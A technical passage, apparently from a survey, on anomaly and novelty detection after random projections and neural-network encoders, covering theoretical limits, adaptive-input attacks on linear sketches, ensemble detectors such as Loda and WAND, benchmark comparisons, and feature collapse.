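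An anomaly that shifts the mean by γ in one residual direction adds about γ² to the score with or without the projection. The signal is therefore about the same size in both cases, but the noise is √(c + 1) times as large with the projection. The next table gives detection rates calculated from the formula, without its error terms, for 10,000 measurements, 30 removed components and a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

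| Size of the shift, in standard deviations | Detected from all 10,000 measurements | Detected after projection to 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 87 percent | 16 percent |
| 30 | over 99 percent | 41 percent |
| 40 | over 99 percent | 76 percent |

To be detected at roughly the same rate, a shift has to be (c + 1)^(1/4) times as large, which is 2.1 times in this case. Halving the size of the smallest detectable anomaly would therefore take far more than twice as many dimensions.

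In return, the designer needs fewer examples. Another theorem shows that the results keep the same order of accuracy when the designer estimates the covariance of the projected data from at least m examples. With 500 examples of 10,000 measurements each, the covariance matrix of the original data has no inverse, but the theorem applies once the designer projects the data to 500 dimensions.

Ding and Kolaczyk checked the variance formula on simulated data with 10,000 measurements. At compression ratios of 20, 50 and 100, the formula predicts variance ratios of 21, 51 and 101, and the simulations gave 20.9, 50.1 and 96.2. Part of the gap at the highest ratio may arise because the theorem requires every large variance to exceed 11 there, and the smallest one in the simulation was 10. Ding and Kolaczyk also report detecting unusual volumes in archived internet traffic with almost 70 percent of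 the power of the uncompressed method at reasonable compression ratios.

The model assumes that all residual directions have the same variance, so the theorems don't cover data in which normal items vary much less in some of these directions than in others. This limitation matters because earlier experiments found some of the best evidence of anomalies in directions where normal items hardly vary.

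### Distance and rarity

Zhao and colleagues argue that a random projection preserves "outlyingness" because it does not heavily distort Euclidean distance. That follows only if outlyingness means Euclidean distance. An item can be very rare and still be close to the normal data in Euclidean distance, as (0, 0, 2) is in the earlier example with standard deviations of 10, 3 and 0.1. Unlike PCA with two components, a random plane almost never discards the third direction completely. Even so, a Gaussian detector fitted to the projected data flags the item in fewer than one random plane in five, because in most planes the large variation along the first two directions makes the item's deviation along the third hard to detect.

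A larger example shows how little the lemma guarantees for such items. Suppose that normal data vary independently in 1,000 directions, with variance 1 in 100 of them and variance 0.0001 in the other 900. The squared distance between two normal items is about 200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 28 across pairs. Moving an item by 10 standard deviations along a low-variance direction shifts it by only 0.1 units, which adds about 0.01 to its squared distances from the others.

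With ε at 10 percent, the lemma allows an error of 20 in a squared distance of 200, which is 2,000 times the 0.01 change caused by the move. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would require an ε of 0.005 percent and, for 10,000 points, about 29 billion dimensions.

A detector that uses neighbour distances in the original space also misses the item, because an increase of 0.01 is too small to detect against a spread of 28. The projection is therefore not the only cause of the miss. The original data do contain evidence of the novelty, since the move adds 100 to the squared Mahalanobis distance, but a projection may or may not preserve enough of that increase for a later Mahalanobis detector to find.

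How much of the move remains depends on whether m exceeds the number of loud directions. If m is 20, all 20 new numbers mix the 100 loud directions, and the move shrinks from 10 standard deviations to about 0.05. If m is 443, the loud directions fill 100 dimensions and the other 343 contain only quiet variation. In those 343 dimensions, a Mahalanobis detector retains on average 343/900 of the move's original squared distance of 100, or about 38. The lemma doesn't guarantee this, because it concerns only Euclidean distance.

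One remedy is to whiten the data first, which rescales every direction to a variance of 1. The squared distance between two normal items is then about 2,000, and the move adds 100, or 5 percent. The lemma still doesn't help, because an ε of 5 percent for 10,000 points requires about 30,500 dimensions and the data have only 1,000. However, a random projection treats all whitened directions alike, so on average it retains a share m/1,000 of the squared Mahalanobis distance. The table compares Mahalanobis detectors that know the covariance exactly, each at a false alarm rate of 5 percent.

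| Data that the detector uses | Added to the squared distance by the move | Moved items flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 directions | 100 | 69 percent |
| Whitened, then projected to 443 | 44 | 42 percent |
| Projected to 443 without whitening | 38 | 35 percent |
| Whitened, then projected to 20 | 2 | 10 percent |
| Projected to 20 without whitening | 0.003 | 5 percent |

Whitening therefore only partly restores detection. With 20 dimensions, it raises the detection rate from chance to twice chance, but the detector still misses nine in ten of the moved items.

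Whitening also removes the main advantage of a random projection, which is that the designer needs no knowledge of the data. Whitening requires a reliable estimate of the whole covariance matrix, and a designer who has one could instead apply the Mahalanobis distance to all 1,000 directions and catch 69 percent.

### Inputs chosen after seeing answers

The lemma also assumes that the points are chosen before the map is drawn at random. Every map A from d dimensions to a smaller number m discards some directions, and adding a vector z along one of them to an item v leaves the description unchanged. If v and v + z differ in length, no rule that uses only the description can give the correct length for both. The lemma shows only that points chosen without regard to the map are very unlikely to be affected by such failures.

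For such points, with m = 1,000 and ε at 50 percent, the tail bound puts the chance of a distortion greater than ε below 2 in 10¹⁸ for each vector. The probability that 10¹⁵ vectors all stay within that limit is therefore above 99.8 percent. The number of vectors that the map can preserve this reliably grows exponentially with m.

Adaptive inputs are different because each answer may reveal something about the map A. Computer scientists study this problem for linear sketches, which are reduced descriptions of the form Av. Someone submits a vector v, and a program called the responder receives only Av and estimates the length of v. In an easier version, the responder only has to distinguish lengths below one threshold from lengths above a slightly higher one. A detector that accepts items near the mean and flags distant ones performs this easier task, with v as the item's difference from the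 mean.

In 2012, Hardt and Woodruff formalised the problem and proved that polynomially many adaptive inputs in m are enough to make any linear sketch fail at a constant rate. Their theorem assumes that the responder may change its rule between rounds of inputs but not within a round. Ahmadian, Cohen and Stemmer later reduced the number of inputs to about m², but with a weaker conclusion. They showed that either the responder makes many errors or some input defeats the best estimator for the inputs submitted so far, though the actual responder might still answer that input correctly.

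In October 2026, Cohen and Stemmer (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, removed that qualification. Their theorem covers every map from d to m dimensions with d greater than 40m, and every relative accuracy α between 0 and 1. They show that a number of adaptive inputs of order

m + α²m² log(2 + α²m)

is enough to force errors. With probability at least 0.9, the interaction then includes a run of consecutive inputs, of a length proportional to m, in which a fixed share of the answers have relative errors of order α. That share can be any constant below one half. It could not be larger in the two-threshold version, because a responder that tosses a coin is wrong at most half of the time.

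The result is stronger because its assumptions heavily favour the responder. The responder has unlimited computing power and knows the map, the procedure behind the inputs and the full history. It also knows the distribution from which each input will come, and it can change its rule after every answer. It sees the current input only through the sketch. The person who submits the inputs sees neither the map nor the sketches. Therefore, no defence that keeps the same map can last much beyond m² inputs, however cleverly it computes the answers.

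At constant accuracy, a sketch of 1,000 numbers can thus withstand roughly a million adaptive inputs, up to logarithmic factors and constants that the theorem doesn't specify. For inputs chosen in advance, the number was 10¹⁵. The sketch withstands fewer adaptive inputs when higher accuracy is required. If α is 0.1, α²m² falls to 10,000. If α is near 1/√m, which is comparable to the random error of the projection itself, a number of inputs proportional to m is enough to break the sketch.

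Known defences come close to this limit. The simplest uses a fresh part of the sketch for each input. A sketch of 1,000 numbers might consist of 50 independent blocks of 20, and an answer from one block reveals nothing about the others. The number of safe inputs then grows roughly in proportion to m. Better defences reuse the whole sketch but limit what each answer reveals, for example by computing many independent estimates of the length and returning their median with added noise. These methods come from differential privacy, a theory of publishing statistics without exposing individual records. They withstand about m² inputs at constant accuracy.

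At higher accuracy, the established defences guarantee protection for only about α⁴m² inputs. Cohen and Stemmer show that a more recent mechanism raises this to about α²m² if m is at least of order 1/α⁴. This guarantee holds only when a single responder answers all the inputs in sequence, not when several copies answer in parallel. They also prove that, for a broad family of input distributions, no procedure can break every sketch with fewer than about α²m² inputs, so the limit seems roughly right.

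These theorems concern Euclidean length. Any novelty score that uses only the reduced description gives v and v + z the same value, but nobody appears to have proved a comparable result on the number of inputs needed for kernel estimates or local outlier factors. The theorems' count also assumes that the map A is secret. Anyone who knows A can find the discarded directions with ordinary linear algebra, without seeing any answers.

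Restricting the possible inputs can provide protection. Cohen and Stemmer note that if all the inputs are zero outside a known set of at most m coordinates, a suitable map allows exact recovery of every input, so there are no errors to find. The extension of the lemma that Kaban uses covers more general sets. If every possible input belongs to a set of low complexity, a single random map of sufficient dimension will, with high probability, approximately preserve all distances within that set. The order in which someone chooses the inputs then makes no difference. Anomalies must also belong to the set, and moving an item along a discarded direction always takes it out of the set.

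## Detectors that combine many projections

One random projection may shrink a novelty until normal variation hides it, while another preserves enough of it to detect. A projection ensemble uses many projections, each with so few dimensions that a few hundred examples can be enough to estimate the density in that projection. Projections that use only some of the features can also leave out irrelevant ones, whose noise masks true outliers, as *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* notes.

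### How Loda works

The best-known detector of this kind is the lightweight on-line detector of anomalies, which Pevný (2016), in *Loda*, built from very weak one-dimensional detectors. It works in four steps:

1. Draw k random vectors w₁, …, wₖ. Each has about √d non-zero weights, placed on randomly chosen features and drawn from the standard normal distribution.
2. Project the normal examples onto each vector and build a histogram of the results, which gives a one-dimensional density estimate p̂ᵢ.
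3. Project the new item onto each vector and look up its density in each histogram.
4. Average the negative logarithms to get the novelty score:

s(x) = −(1/k) Σᵢ log p̂ᵢ(wᵢᵀx).

If the k projected values were independent, the sum of their log densities would equal the log of their joint density. The values are usually strongly dependent, so the score measures how unusual an item is on average across the projections and does not account for unusual combinations of projected values.

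Loda needs about k√d multiplications and k lookups to score an item. With 100 features and 100 projections, that is 1,000 multiplications, whereas comparing the item with 10,000 stored examples takes a million. Loda also suits data streams, because it learns from a new example by only adding one to a bin in each histogram. If an item lacks a feature, Loda skips the projections that use it.

The zeros in the vectors also let Loda name the features responsible for a high score. For feature j, let A be the average of −log p̂ᵢ over the projections that use the feature, and B the average over those that don't. With variances V_A and V_B within the two groups, and n_A and n_B projections in them, Loda computes

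tⱼ = (A − B) / √(V_A/n_A + V_B/n_B).

This is the statistic of a one-sided t-test. A large value means that the item looks more unusual in views that include feature j.

Pevný tested Loda on 36 datasets from the public UCI repository, both with a fixed training set and on streams. He reports that it matched or outperformed the best detectors of the time. It ranks much lower in later benchmarks.

RS-Hash, introduced by Saket Sathe and Charu Aggarwal in 2016, is one of two related methods that count examples in cells instead of building separate histograms. In each of several hundred trials, it picks a few of the original features, lays a grid of random width and position over a small sample of the data, and counts the examples that share the item's cell. The score is the average logarithm of the count, and a low score indicates a novelty. Since each cell involves several features, RS-Hash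 can detect when two features depart from their usual relationship, but only in trials that pick both and use cells narrower than that departure.

Emaad Manzoor, Hemank Lamba and Leman Akoglu designed xStream (2018) for streams in which new features can appear at any time. It derives each feature's random weight from a hash of the feature's name, so a new feature needs no new projection table. It then repeatedly divides the projected space, halving the cells along one randomly chosen coordinate at a time, and counts the examples in each cell at every level, so an example can stand out at a coarse or a fine scale.

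### What the projections cover

If the k projection vectors are the rows of a matrix W, the ensemble wholly discards a direction v only if Wv = 0, meaning that movement along v changes none of the projected values. No such direction remains once the vectors span the original space. With 100 features, 100 Loda projections nearly always span the space. With 1,000 features, 100 projections leave at least 900 independent directions discarded. Each projection then uses about 32 features, so roughly 39 of the 1,000 appear in no projection at all.

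A detector can accept items arbitrarily far from its training examples even when its projection vectors span the space. A histogram is empty beyond the range of its examples, and since the logarithm of zero is infinite, an implementation has to substitute some small density, such as 10⁻¹². With that value, one projection can raise the average score over 100 projections by only about 0.3, however far out the item lies. When 100 vectors just span 100 dimensions, each vector has a direction along which only the projection onto that vector changes. An item can move any distance in that direction and may still be accepted.

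Using more projections reduces this problem. With 1,000 dense random vectors in 100 dimensions, moving a point in any direction changes at least 901 of its projected values, although many of the changes can still be too small to detect.

### A broken pattern among 100 features

Suppose 100 features all measure nearly the same thing. Each equals a common factor with standard deviation 1 plus an independent residual with standard deviation 0.1. Adding 1 to the seventh feature of an otherwise normal item moves that feature by only about one of its own standard deviations, but shifts it relative to the other 99 by about ten residual standard deviations.

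A projection with weights w₁, …, w₁₀₀ that add up to S has variance S² + 0.01 Σwⱼ² over normal items. The S² comes from the common factor and the rest from the residuals. The change moves the projected value by w₇, which in standard deviations is

|w₇| / √(S² + 0.01 Σwⱼ²).

| Projection | Sum of weights | Standard deviation over normal items | Shift, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
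| Average of all features | 1 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Feature 7 alone | 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Feature 7 minus half of feature 8 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| Feature 7 minus feature 8 | 0 | 0.14 | 7.1 |
| Feature 7 minus the average of the others | 0 | 0.10 | 9.9 |

A projection can shift the item by more than three standard deviations only if its weights add up to less than a third of w₇, so they have to cancel the common factor almost completely. Loda's ten random weights rarely cancel it that closely. Their sum has a standard deviation of 3.2, and a typical projection that includes feature 7 shifts the item by about 0.3 standard deviations. Only about 3 in 100 of those projections shift it by more than three, and only one projection in ten includes feature 7, so a Loda detector with 100 projections has about a one in four chance of containing at least one that reveals the change. Dense projections, which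 give weight to all 100 features, are worse for this item, since fewer than one in 10,000 reveals the change.

The full Mahalanobis distance detects over 99 percent of such items at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, because it accounts for the correlations. A detector can keep much of this ability after random projection if it analyses the projected values together. Any two projections have a combination in which the common factor cancels exactly, and a joint Gaussian model uses all such combinations. With 20 dense projections, a joint Mahalanobis detector detects about three quarters of the changed items, even though hardly any of the 20 values is unusual by itself. *Deep Random Projection Outlyingness for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2021) includes a detector of this type, which computes a robust Mahalanobis distance inside each multidimensional random projection. Unlike one-dimensional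 histograms, this method needs a covariance matrix for each projection and assumes that the accept region within it is elliptical.

### What one random direction can distinguish

Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that two distributions are the same if their projections onto every line are identical (*A Cramér-Wold theorem for elliptical distributions*, 2022). *LeJEPA* (2025) gives a short proof. At a vector t, the characteristic function of a random vector X is the average of exp(i tᵀX), which depends on X only through the projection tᵀX. If all the projections agree, the characteristic functions therefore agree. The distributions are then the same, because a characteristic function determines its distribution.

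The theorem requires projections onto every direction. Suppose one distribution puts equal probability on the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), and another on (0, 1) and (1, 0). In both, each coordinate is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the projections onto the two axes are identical. The sum of the coordinates distinguishes the distributions, because it is 0 or 2 in the first and always 1 in the second. For any finite list of directions, there are two different distributions whose projections onto all of those directions match.

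Fewer directions are enough if the distributions are well behaved. *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2025) reviews several such results. For elliptical distributions, which include the Gaussian, d(d + 1)/2 suitably chosen directions are enough, or 5,050 for 100 features.

A theorem by Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford from 2007 goes much further. Let mₙ be the average of ‖x‖ⁿ under a distribution P, and suppose that every mₙ is finite and that

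Σₙ mₙ^(−1/n) = ∞.

This condition limits how heavy the tails of P can be, and Gaussian and bounded distributions satisfy it. If another distribution Q has the same projections as P on a set of directions with positive measure, then Q = P. So if P and Q differ, their projections onto a single direction drawn at random also differ with probability 1.

That guarantee assumes complete knowledge of both projected distributions, which a detector judging one item doesn't have. In the common-factor example, the changed items are typically shifted by only 0.1 standard deviations along a dense random direction. A test would need nearly 800 changed items from the same source to detect that difference with 80 percent probability. A detector with a 5 percent false alarm rate has a 5.1 percent chance of flagging a single changed item. The same limit affects tests of whole samples. *Tests for High-Dimensional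 Covariance Matrices Using Random Matrix Projection* (2015) warns that different single projections of the same data can lead to opposite conclusions.

Projections in every direction are together enough to distinguish any two distributions, but they can still fail to reveal that a single item is novel. Suppose normal items are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 10 in 100 dimensions. Every one-dimensional projection of these items is close to a standard bell curve. An item at the centre of the sphere is 10 units from every normal item, but it projects to 0 in every direction, where the bell curve peaks. Loda would therefore give it close to the lowest possible novelty score, however many projections it used.

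### Average, maximum and worst direction

When only a few projections reveal a novelty, detection depends on how the detector combines them. Suppose one of a Loda detector's 100 projections for the common-factor data is the difference between features 7 and 8, and the other 99 measure almost only the common factor. For a Gaussian projection, −log p̂ is a constant plus half the squared distance from the mean in standard deviations. The revealing projection therefore contributes about 25, but averaging over 100 projections reduces this to 0.25. Ordinary variation in the common factor moves the average by more than that, so the detector flags only about 7 percent of the changed items at a false alarm rate of 5 percent. A detector that uses the largest deviation in any projection flags practically all of them.

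The maximum has its own cost, because every additional view is another chance for a normal item to look extreme. At a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the threshold is 1.96 standard deviations with one view, 3.47 with 100 independent views and 4.56 with 10,000. The best rule depends on how a novelty spreads across the views, as a calculation for 100 independent Gaussian views shows:

| Novelty | Flagged by the average | Flagged by the maximum |
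| --- | --- | --- |
| Shift of 5 standard deviations in one view | 50 percent | 94 percent |
| Shift of 1 standard deviation in every view | over 99 percent | 49 percent |

Both rules need the same projections, so they cost about the same to compute.

A third approach looks for the direction in which the item is most extreme. Stahel–Donoho outlyingness, named after Werner Stahel and David Donoho, is

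O(x) = max over directions u of |uᵀx − median(uᵀX)| / MAD(uᵀX),

where X stands for the normal examples and MAD is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. If the mean and standard deviation replace the median and MAD, the maximum is exactly the Mahalanobis distance. The search would therefore find the broken pattern among the 100 features.

Searching all directions raises the threshold further. Navarro-Esteban and Cuesta-Albertos (2020), in *High-dimensional outlier detection using random projections*, prove that a threshold for the most extreme item in a Gaussian sample grows like √d. In 100 dimensions, the threshold for one item at a 5 percent false alarm rate is 11.2 standard deviations. With the 100 independent views in the table, the full search flags the same items as the average, so it catches half of the novelties that shift a single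 view by five standard deviations. The search fails if there are at least as many dimensions as examples, because all the examples then project to the same value along some direction, and almost any new item is infinitely outlying along it.

The search also takes a lot of computation. *Uniform convergence rates for the approximated halfspace and projection depth* (Nagy, Dyckerhoff and Mozharovskyi, 2019) studies the usual shortcut, which is to try many random directions and keep the one in which the item looks most outlying. One of the measures it covers is halfspace depth, the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat boundary through the item. This depth is close to 0 for an outlier and 0.5 at the centre of a symmetric distribution. Computing it exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast in many dimensions.

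For a broad class of bell-shaped distributions, 10,000 random directions give an error bound of 0.03 in 5 dimensions, 0.12 in 10 and 0.23 in 20. Nagy and colleagues consider this too imprecise for practical use beyond five dimensions. An incomplete search can only make an item look more central than it is, which is the kind of error that matters most for a gate.

Navarro-Esteban and Cuesta-Albertos limit the number of directions by deciding after each one whether to continue. Their procedure needs no covariance matrix, so it also works when the dimensions outnumber the examples:

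1. Choose a lower limit a and an upper limit b.
2. Project the item and the examples onto a random direction, and measure the item's distance from the centre in units of the examples' spread.
3. If the distance exceeds b, flag the item. If it is below a, accept the item. Otherwise, draw another direction and repeat.

With 500 dimensions and 100 examples, a decision usually takes under two seconds. But the detector accepts an item if it looks ordinary in just one projection, and the item with the changed seventh feature looks ordinary in most of them. To set a and b, Navarro-Esteban and Cuesta-Albertos treat the item as a random point at a given Mahalanobis distance. The resulting error rates average over all the directions in which an outlier might lie, so the rate for one particular direction may be quite different.

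Adding directions chosen to reveal outliers can improve on random projections alone. Peña and Prieto (2007), in *Combining Random and Specific Directions for Outlier Detection and Robust Estimation*, also use the directions in which the projected data have the largest or smallest kurtosis, a measure of how heavy the tails are. They use both extremes because a few outliers can raise kurtosis and a sizeable cluster of them can lower it. This works when the outliers are already in the data, but a training set of only normal examples contains no novelties to affect the kurtosis.

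The same limitation applies to WAND, a recent compromise between the average and the maximum, introduced in *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (Diop, 2026). WAND scores items along 1,024 random directions and along each original feature, counting only the part of a deviation that exceeds the largest deviation expected among normal items. It then averages the scores, giving more weight to directions in which some item in the batch stands out. If the batch contains only normal items, few directions get extra weight, and if none do, WAND uses the plain average.

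Diop tested WAND on simulated data with 50 to 200 strongly correlated features. Some anomalies broke the correlations by moving three or six features along the direction in which they normally vary least together. ECOD, which examines each feature separately, detected these anomalies with an AUROC of 53 percent, compared with 91 percent for WAND. WAND was less accurate at identifying the features responsible, and its feature rankings had an AUROC of 66 to 68 percent for broken correlations, compared with 98 to 99 percent when the features had shifted independently.

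Diop also proves a lower bound on the share of directions that reveal an anomaly. For an anomaly that clears the threshold by a margin τ, the bound is proportional to (τ/√d)^(d−1) when τ is small compared with √d, so it is practically zero in high dimensions. Yet halving the number of random directions to 512 changed the average AUROC on real data by less than 0.3 points. The anomalies in those datasets are evidently much easier to find than the bound guarantees.

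### Results on tabular data

Two studies from 2026 compare these detectors on the 47 tabular datasets of ADBench, the standard public benchmark. In *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection*, Bershtman and Cohen (2026) fitted each detector twice, once to data containing unlabelled anomalies and once to normal items only. Diop (2026) fitted and tested each detector on the same unlabelled data. The table gives average AUROCs in percent.

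| Detector | Bershtman and Cohen, mixed data | Bershtman and Cohen, normal data only | Diop, mixed data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loda | 66.0 | 69.8 | 65.5 |
| PCA | 72.5 | 76.7 | 74.1 |
| One histogram per feature (HBOS) | 74.4 | 77.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 73.9 | 85.1 | 72.9 |
| Isolation Forest | 76.4 | 79.6 | 76.2 |
| The study's own best method | 80.0 | 85.9 | 77.7 |

Loda came 16th of 18 detectors when Bershtman and Cohen fitted them to normal data only, and 17th on mixed data. Like Loda, HBOS adds up negative log densities from one-dimensional histograms, but it uses the original features instead of random mixtures of them. It scored about eight points higher in every column, so mixing the features seems to have hurt detection more than it helped on these datasets.

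Some of the gap may come from the implementation. Pevný's method fits the number of histogram bins to the data, whereas PyOD, the software library that Diop used for Loda, defaults to ten bins and 100 projections. PyOD's default PCA detector uses all the components and gives the low-variance ones more weight, so its results don't show how well a detector works after discarding components.

Random views of the data can still help a stronger detector. Bershtman and Cohen's best method, FOCUS, measures nearest-neighbour distances in the features of a neural network trained on synthetic tables. It runs the network on all the original features and on random halves of them. In a version without fine-tuning, adding the random halves raised the average AUROC on mixed data by 1.9 points. WAND scores higher than Loda, which suggests that random directions are not Loda's main problem, although the two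 methods differ in the number of directions, the density of the weights and how they combine scores.

The averages don't show the large differences between datasets. In Diop's results, Loda had an AUROC of 99.2 percent on the musk dataset, which has 166 features. On a dataset of handwritten digits with 78 features, it had 42.6 percent, worse than guessing, while nearest neighbours had 83.7 percent.

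ADBench's anomalies may also be too easy to detect. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *MacrOData* that they are mostly global outliers, which stand out in many features at once and resemble Gaussian noise. They also point out that nearly half of the datasets have fewer than 20 features. Averaging works best on anomalies that are slightly unusual in every view, so the choice of benchmark is unlikely to explain Loda's low scores. Broken correlations like the one in the common-factor example are probably rarer in ADBench.

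Ding and colleagues assembled a larger benchmark of 2,446 datasets and tested 14 detectors, each fitted to normal items only. Isolation Forest had an average rank of 9.6, behind the local outlier factor at 6.2, although it was the strongest of the older methods on mixed ADBench data. The different anomalies may not explain this reversal, because the local outlier factor also ranked ahead of Isolation Forest when Bershtman and Cohen fitted both to normal items only. Ding and colleagues did not test Loda or PCA.

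## Novelty lost in features learned by neural networks

The discarded directions of a linear map can be computed from its table of weights. A neural-network encoder has no such table. For a small step v away from an item x, its features change by roughly

T(x + v) − T(x) ≈ J(x)v,

where J(x) is the table of the features' derivatives at x. If there are fewer features than measurements, some directions v give J(x)v = 0, but these directions differ from item to item and are reliable only for small steps. One common image classifier turns a picture of 3,072 numbers into 640 features. Every picture therefore has at least 2,432 independent directions along which a small change hardly affects the features. Which directions these are depends largely on the task used to train the network.

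### Features trained to classify

A classifier needs only the measurements that help separate the known classes. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) give a toy example with two independent measurements, x₁ and x₂, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The class is the sign of x₁, apart from a few wrong labels. The best classifier ignores x₂, so a network can drop it without losing accuracy. If it does, the item (1, 1000) has the same features as (1, 0), although its x₂ value is 1,000 standard deviations from the mean.

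This is an example of feature collapse, in which an encoder maps unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones. Whether the loss matters depends on what x₂ measures. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that an extreme medical reading deserves attention, while an extreme temperature on a distant planet may not. The class labels can't be used to distinguish these cases, because they are unrelated to x₂ in both.

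The same effect occurs with real images. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used pictures of dogs as the anomalies. The network's features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing.

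Some training methods encourage collapse. Deep kernel learning puts a Gaussian process, a predictor whose uncertainty normally grows away from its examples, on top of a network's features. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) trace the problem to a term in the training objective, log det(K + σ²I), where K lists how similar the training items' features are to one another and σ² is the noise variance. Training favors small values of this term, and moving features together makes it smaller. For two items with similarity k, the determinant of K is 1 − k², which falls from 1 to 0.02 as k rises from 0 to 0.99. In a two-dimensional demonstration, an unconstrained network flattened the plane onto a line, which put a point far from both classes on top of one of them.

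### Training that preserves distances

The main reply is to train the encoder so that different inputs keep different features. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, express this as two bounds. For all inputs x and x′,

K_L‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖T(x) − T(x′)‖ ≤ K_U‖x − x′‖,

with K_L above 0. The lower bound rules out collapse, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

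An encoder that reduces dimension cannot satisfy the lower bound for every input, because the bound requires a one-to-one map and a continuous map to fewer dimensions cannot be one-to-one. At best, the bound holds on a lower-dimensional set of images, and anomalies may lie outside that set. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) tests a variant that appends the raw input to the features. This guarantees the lower bound with K_L = 1, but the density would then have to be estimated in more dimensions than the original data had.

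Designers use two main methods to approximate the bounds. One penalises the network during training if the gradient of its output with respect to the input is too small or too large. In the 2020 version by van Amersfoort and colleagues, that output is a single number, the sum of the similarities to all the classes, so the penalty acts on only one direction at each input. They acknowledge that collapse in the other directions remains mathematically possible, and that they cannot fully explain why the penalty works.

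The other method combines residual connections with spectral normalisation. A residual block outputs x + g(x), and spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch the difference between two inputs. If g stretches differences by at most a factor c below 1, then by the triangle inequality the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With c = 0.9, ten blocks could shrink a distance by a factor of ten billion. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) finds that such networks roughly preserve distances in practice, but only for the low-frequency part of an image. That part leaves out fine detail, so the finding gives little assurance that the features would preserve a hairline crack.

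Mukhoti and colleagues trained a network with spectral normalisation on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and fitted one Gaussian to the features of each class. The table compares the AUROC of this method and others, averaged over 25 runs.

| Method | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier, uncertainty of its prediction | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
| Gradient penalty, distance to class centres | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
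| Spectral normalisation, Gaussian process | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| Spectral normalisation, Gaussian density | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Five ordinary classifiers, combined uncertainty | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

The Gaussian density beats the ordinary classifier by two to three and a half points. The score changed along with the training, so the table does not show how much of the gain comes from preserving distances. Van Amersfoort and colleagues reported a larger effect in 2021. In one form of deep kernel learning, the AUROC on house numbers was 95.9 percent with distance preservation and 49.8 percent without it, but the two networks also had different architectures, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of distance preservation either. A second form reached 87.6 percent without the constraint, so removing the constraint does not by itself reduce detection to chance.

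*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) isolates the effect better by keeping the basic architecture fixed. The network was trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, with images of house numbers as the far anomalies. Adding spectral normalisation and a residual connection raised the AUROC from 54.4 to 62.8 percent for an ensemble trained with labels. A second score, trained without labels to be near zero on normal features, remained worse than guessing on the house numbers. On the other five CIFAR-10 classes, its AUROC rose only from 45.6 to 50.5 percent.

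More regularisation doesn't reliably help either. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) varied its strength in several methods in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*. In the distance-preserving methods, strength was not closely related to how well they detected anomalies or how well their uncertainty estimates identified wrong predictions. More regularisation clearly helped only a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features. They suspect that Euclidean distance between images means little, since shifting an image by one pixel can produce a larger distance than adding a small defect.

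Distances between measurements in a table are often more meaningful. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, compared 17 methods on tabular problems for which they could calculate the true uncertainty. The best three were a spectrally normalised network with a Gaussian process output and two Gaussian processes applied directly to the measurements, without an encoder.

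### Training without labels

Class labels encourage a network to drop everything else. A network trained without them learns from a surrogate task instead, such as recognising that two altered images are copies of the same picture. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove that this training can also discard the information that defines the novelty, a failure they call label blindness.

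Their theorem uses mutual information, I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b and is zero when the two are independent. It makes three assumptions:

1. Each input x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂.
2. The answer y to the surrogate task depends only on x₁.
3. The features z retain everything in x that helps to predict y, and among all such features they minimise I(x; z) − βI(z; y), where β is a constant. In other words, training compresses the input as far as the task allows.

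Therefore I(x₂; z) = 0, which means the features contain no information about x₂. For example, if x₁ is a person's identity and x₂ is their facial expression, features trained only to recognise identity contain no information about the expression.

A short version of the proof goes as follows. All features that satisfy the third assumption's first requirement have the same I(z; y), so training only has to minimise I(x; z). This cannot be less than I(z; y), and the features z = y reach that minimum. The chain rule splits the total into

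I(x; z) = I(x₁; z) + I(x₂; z | x₁).

The first term alone is at least I(z; y), because y depends only on x₁. The second term must therefore be zero at the minimum, so z adds no information about x₂ once x₁ is known. Since x₁ itself contains no information about x₂, z contains none either.

Yang and colleagues extend the result to normal data selected by a label that depends only on x₂, such as photographs of happy and neutral faces. The selection leaves x₁ unchanged, so recording the expression still does not help in training. If z is also independent of x₂ for new items, angry faces have the same feature distribution as happy ones, and by the data-processing inequality no detector using those features can do better than chance.

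That last step needs an extra assumption, because minimising the objective on happy and neutral faces constrains the encoder only on those faces. An encoder could discard the difference between happy and neutral expressions and still respond to anger, which was absent from the training data. The theorem removes any reason for this to happen but does not rule it out.

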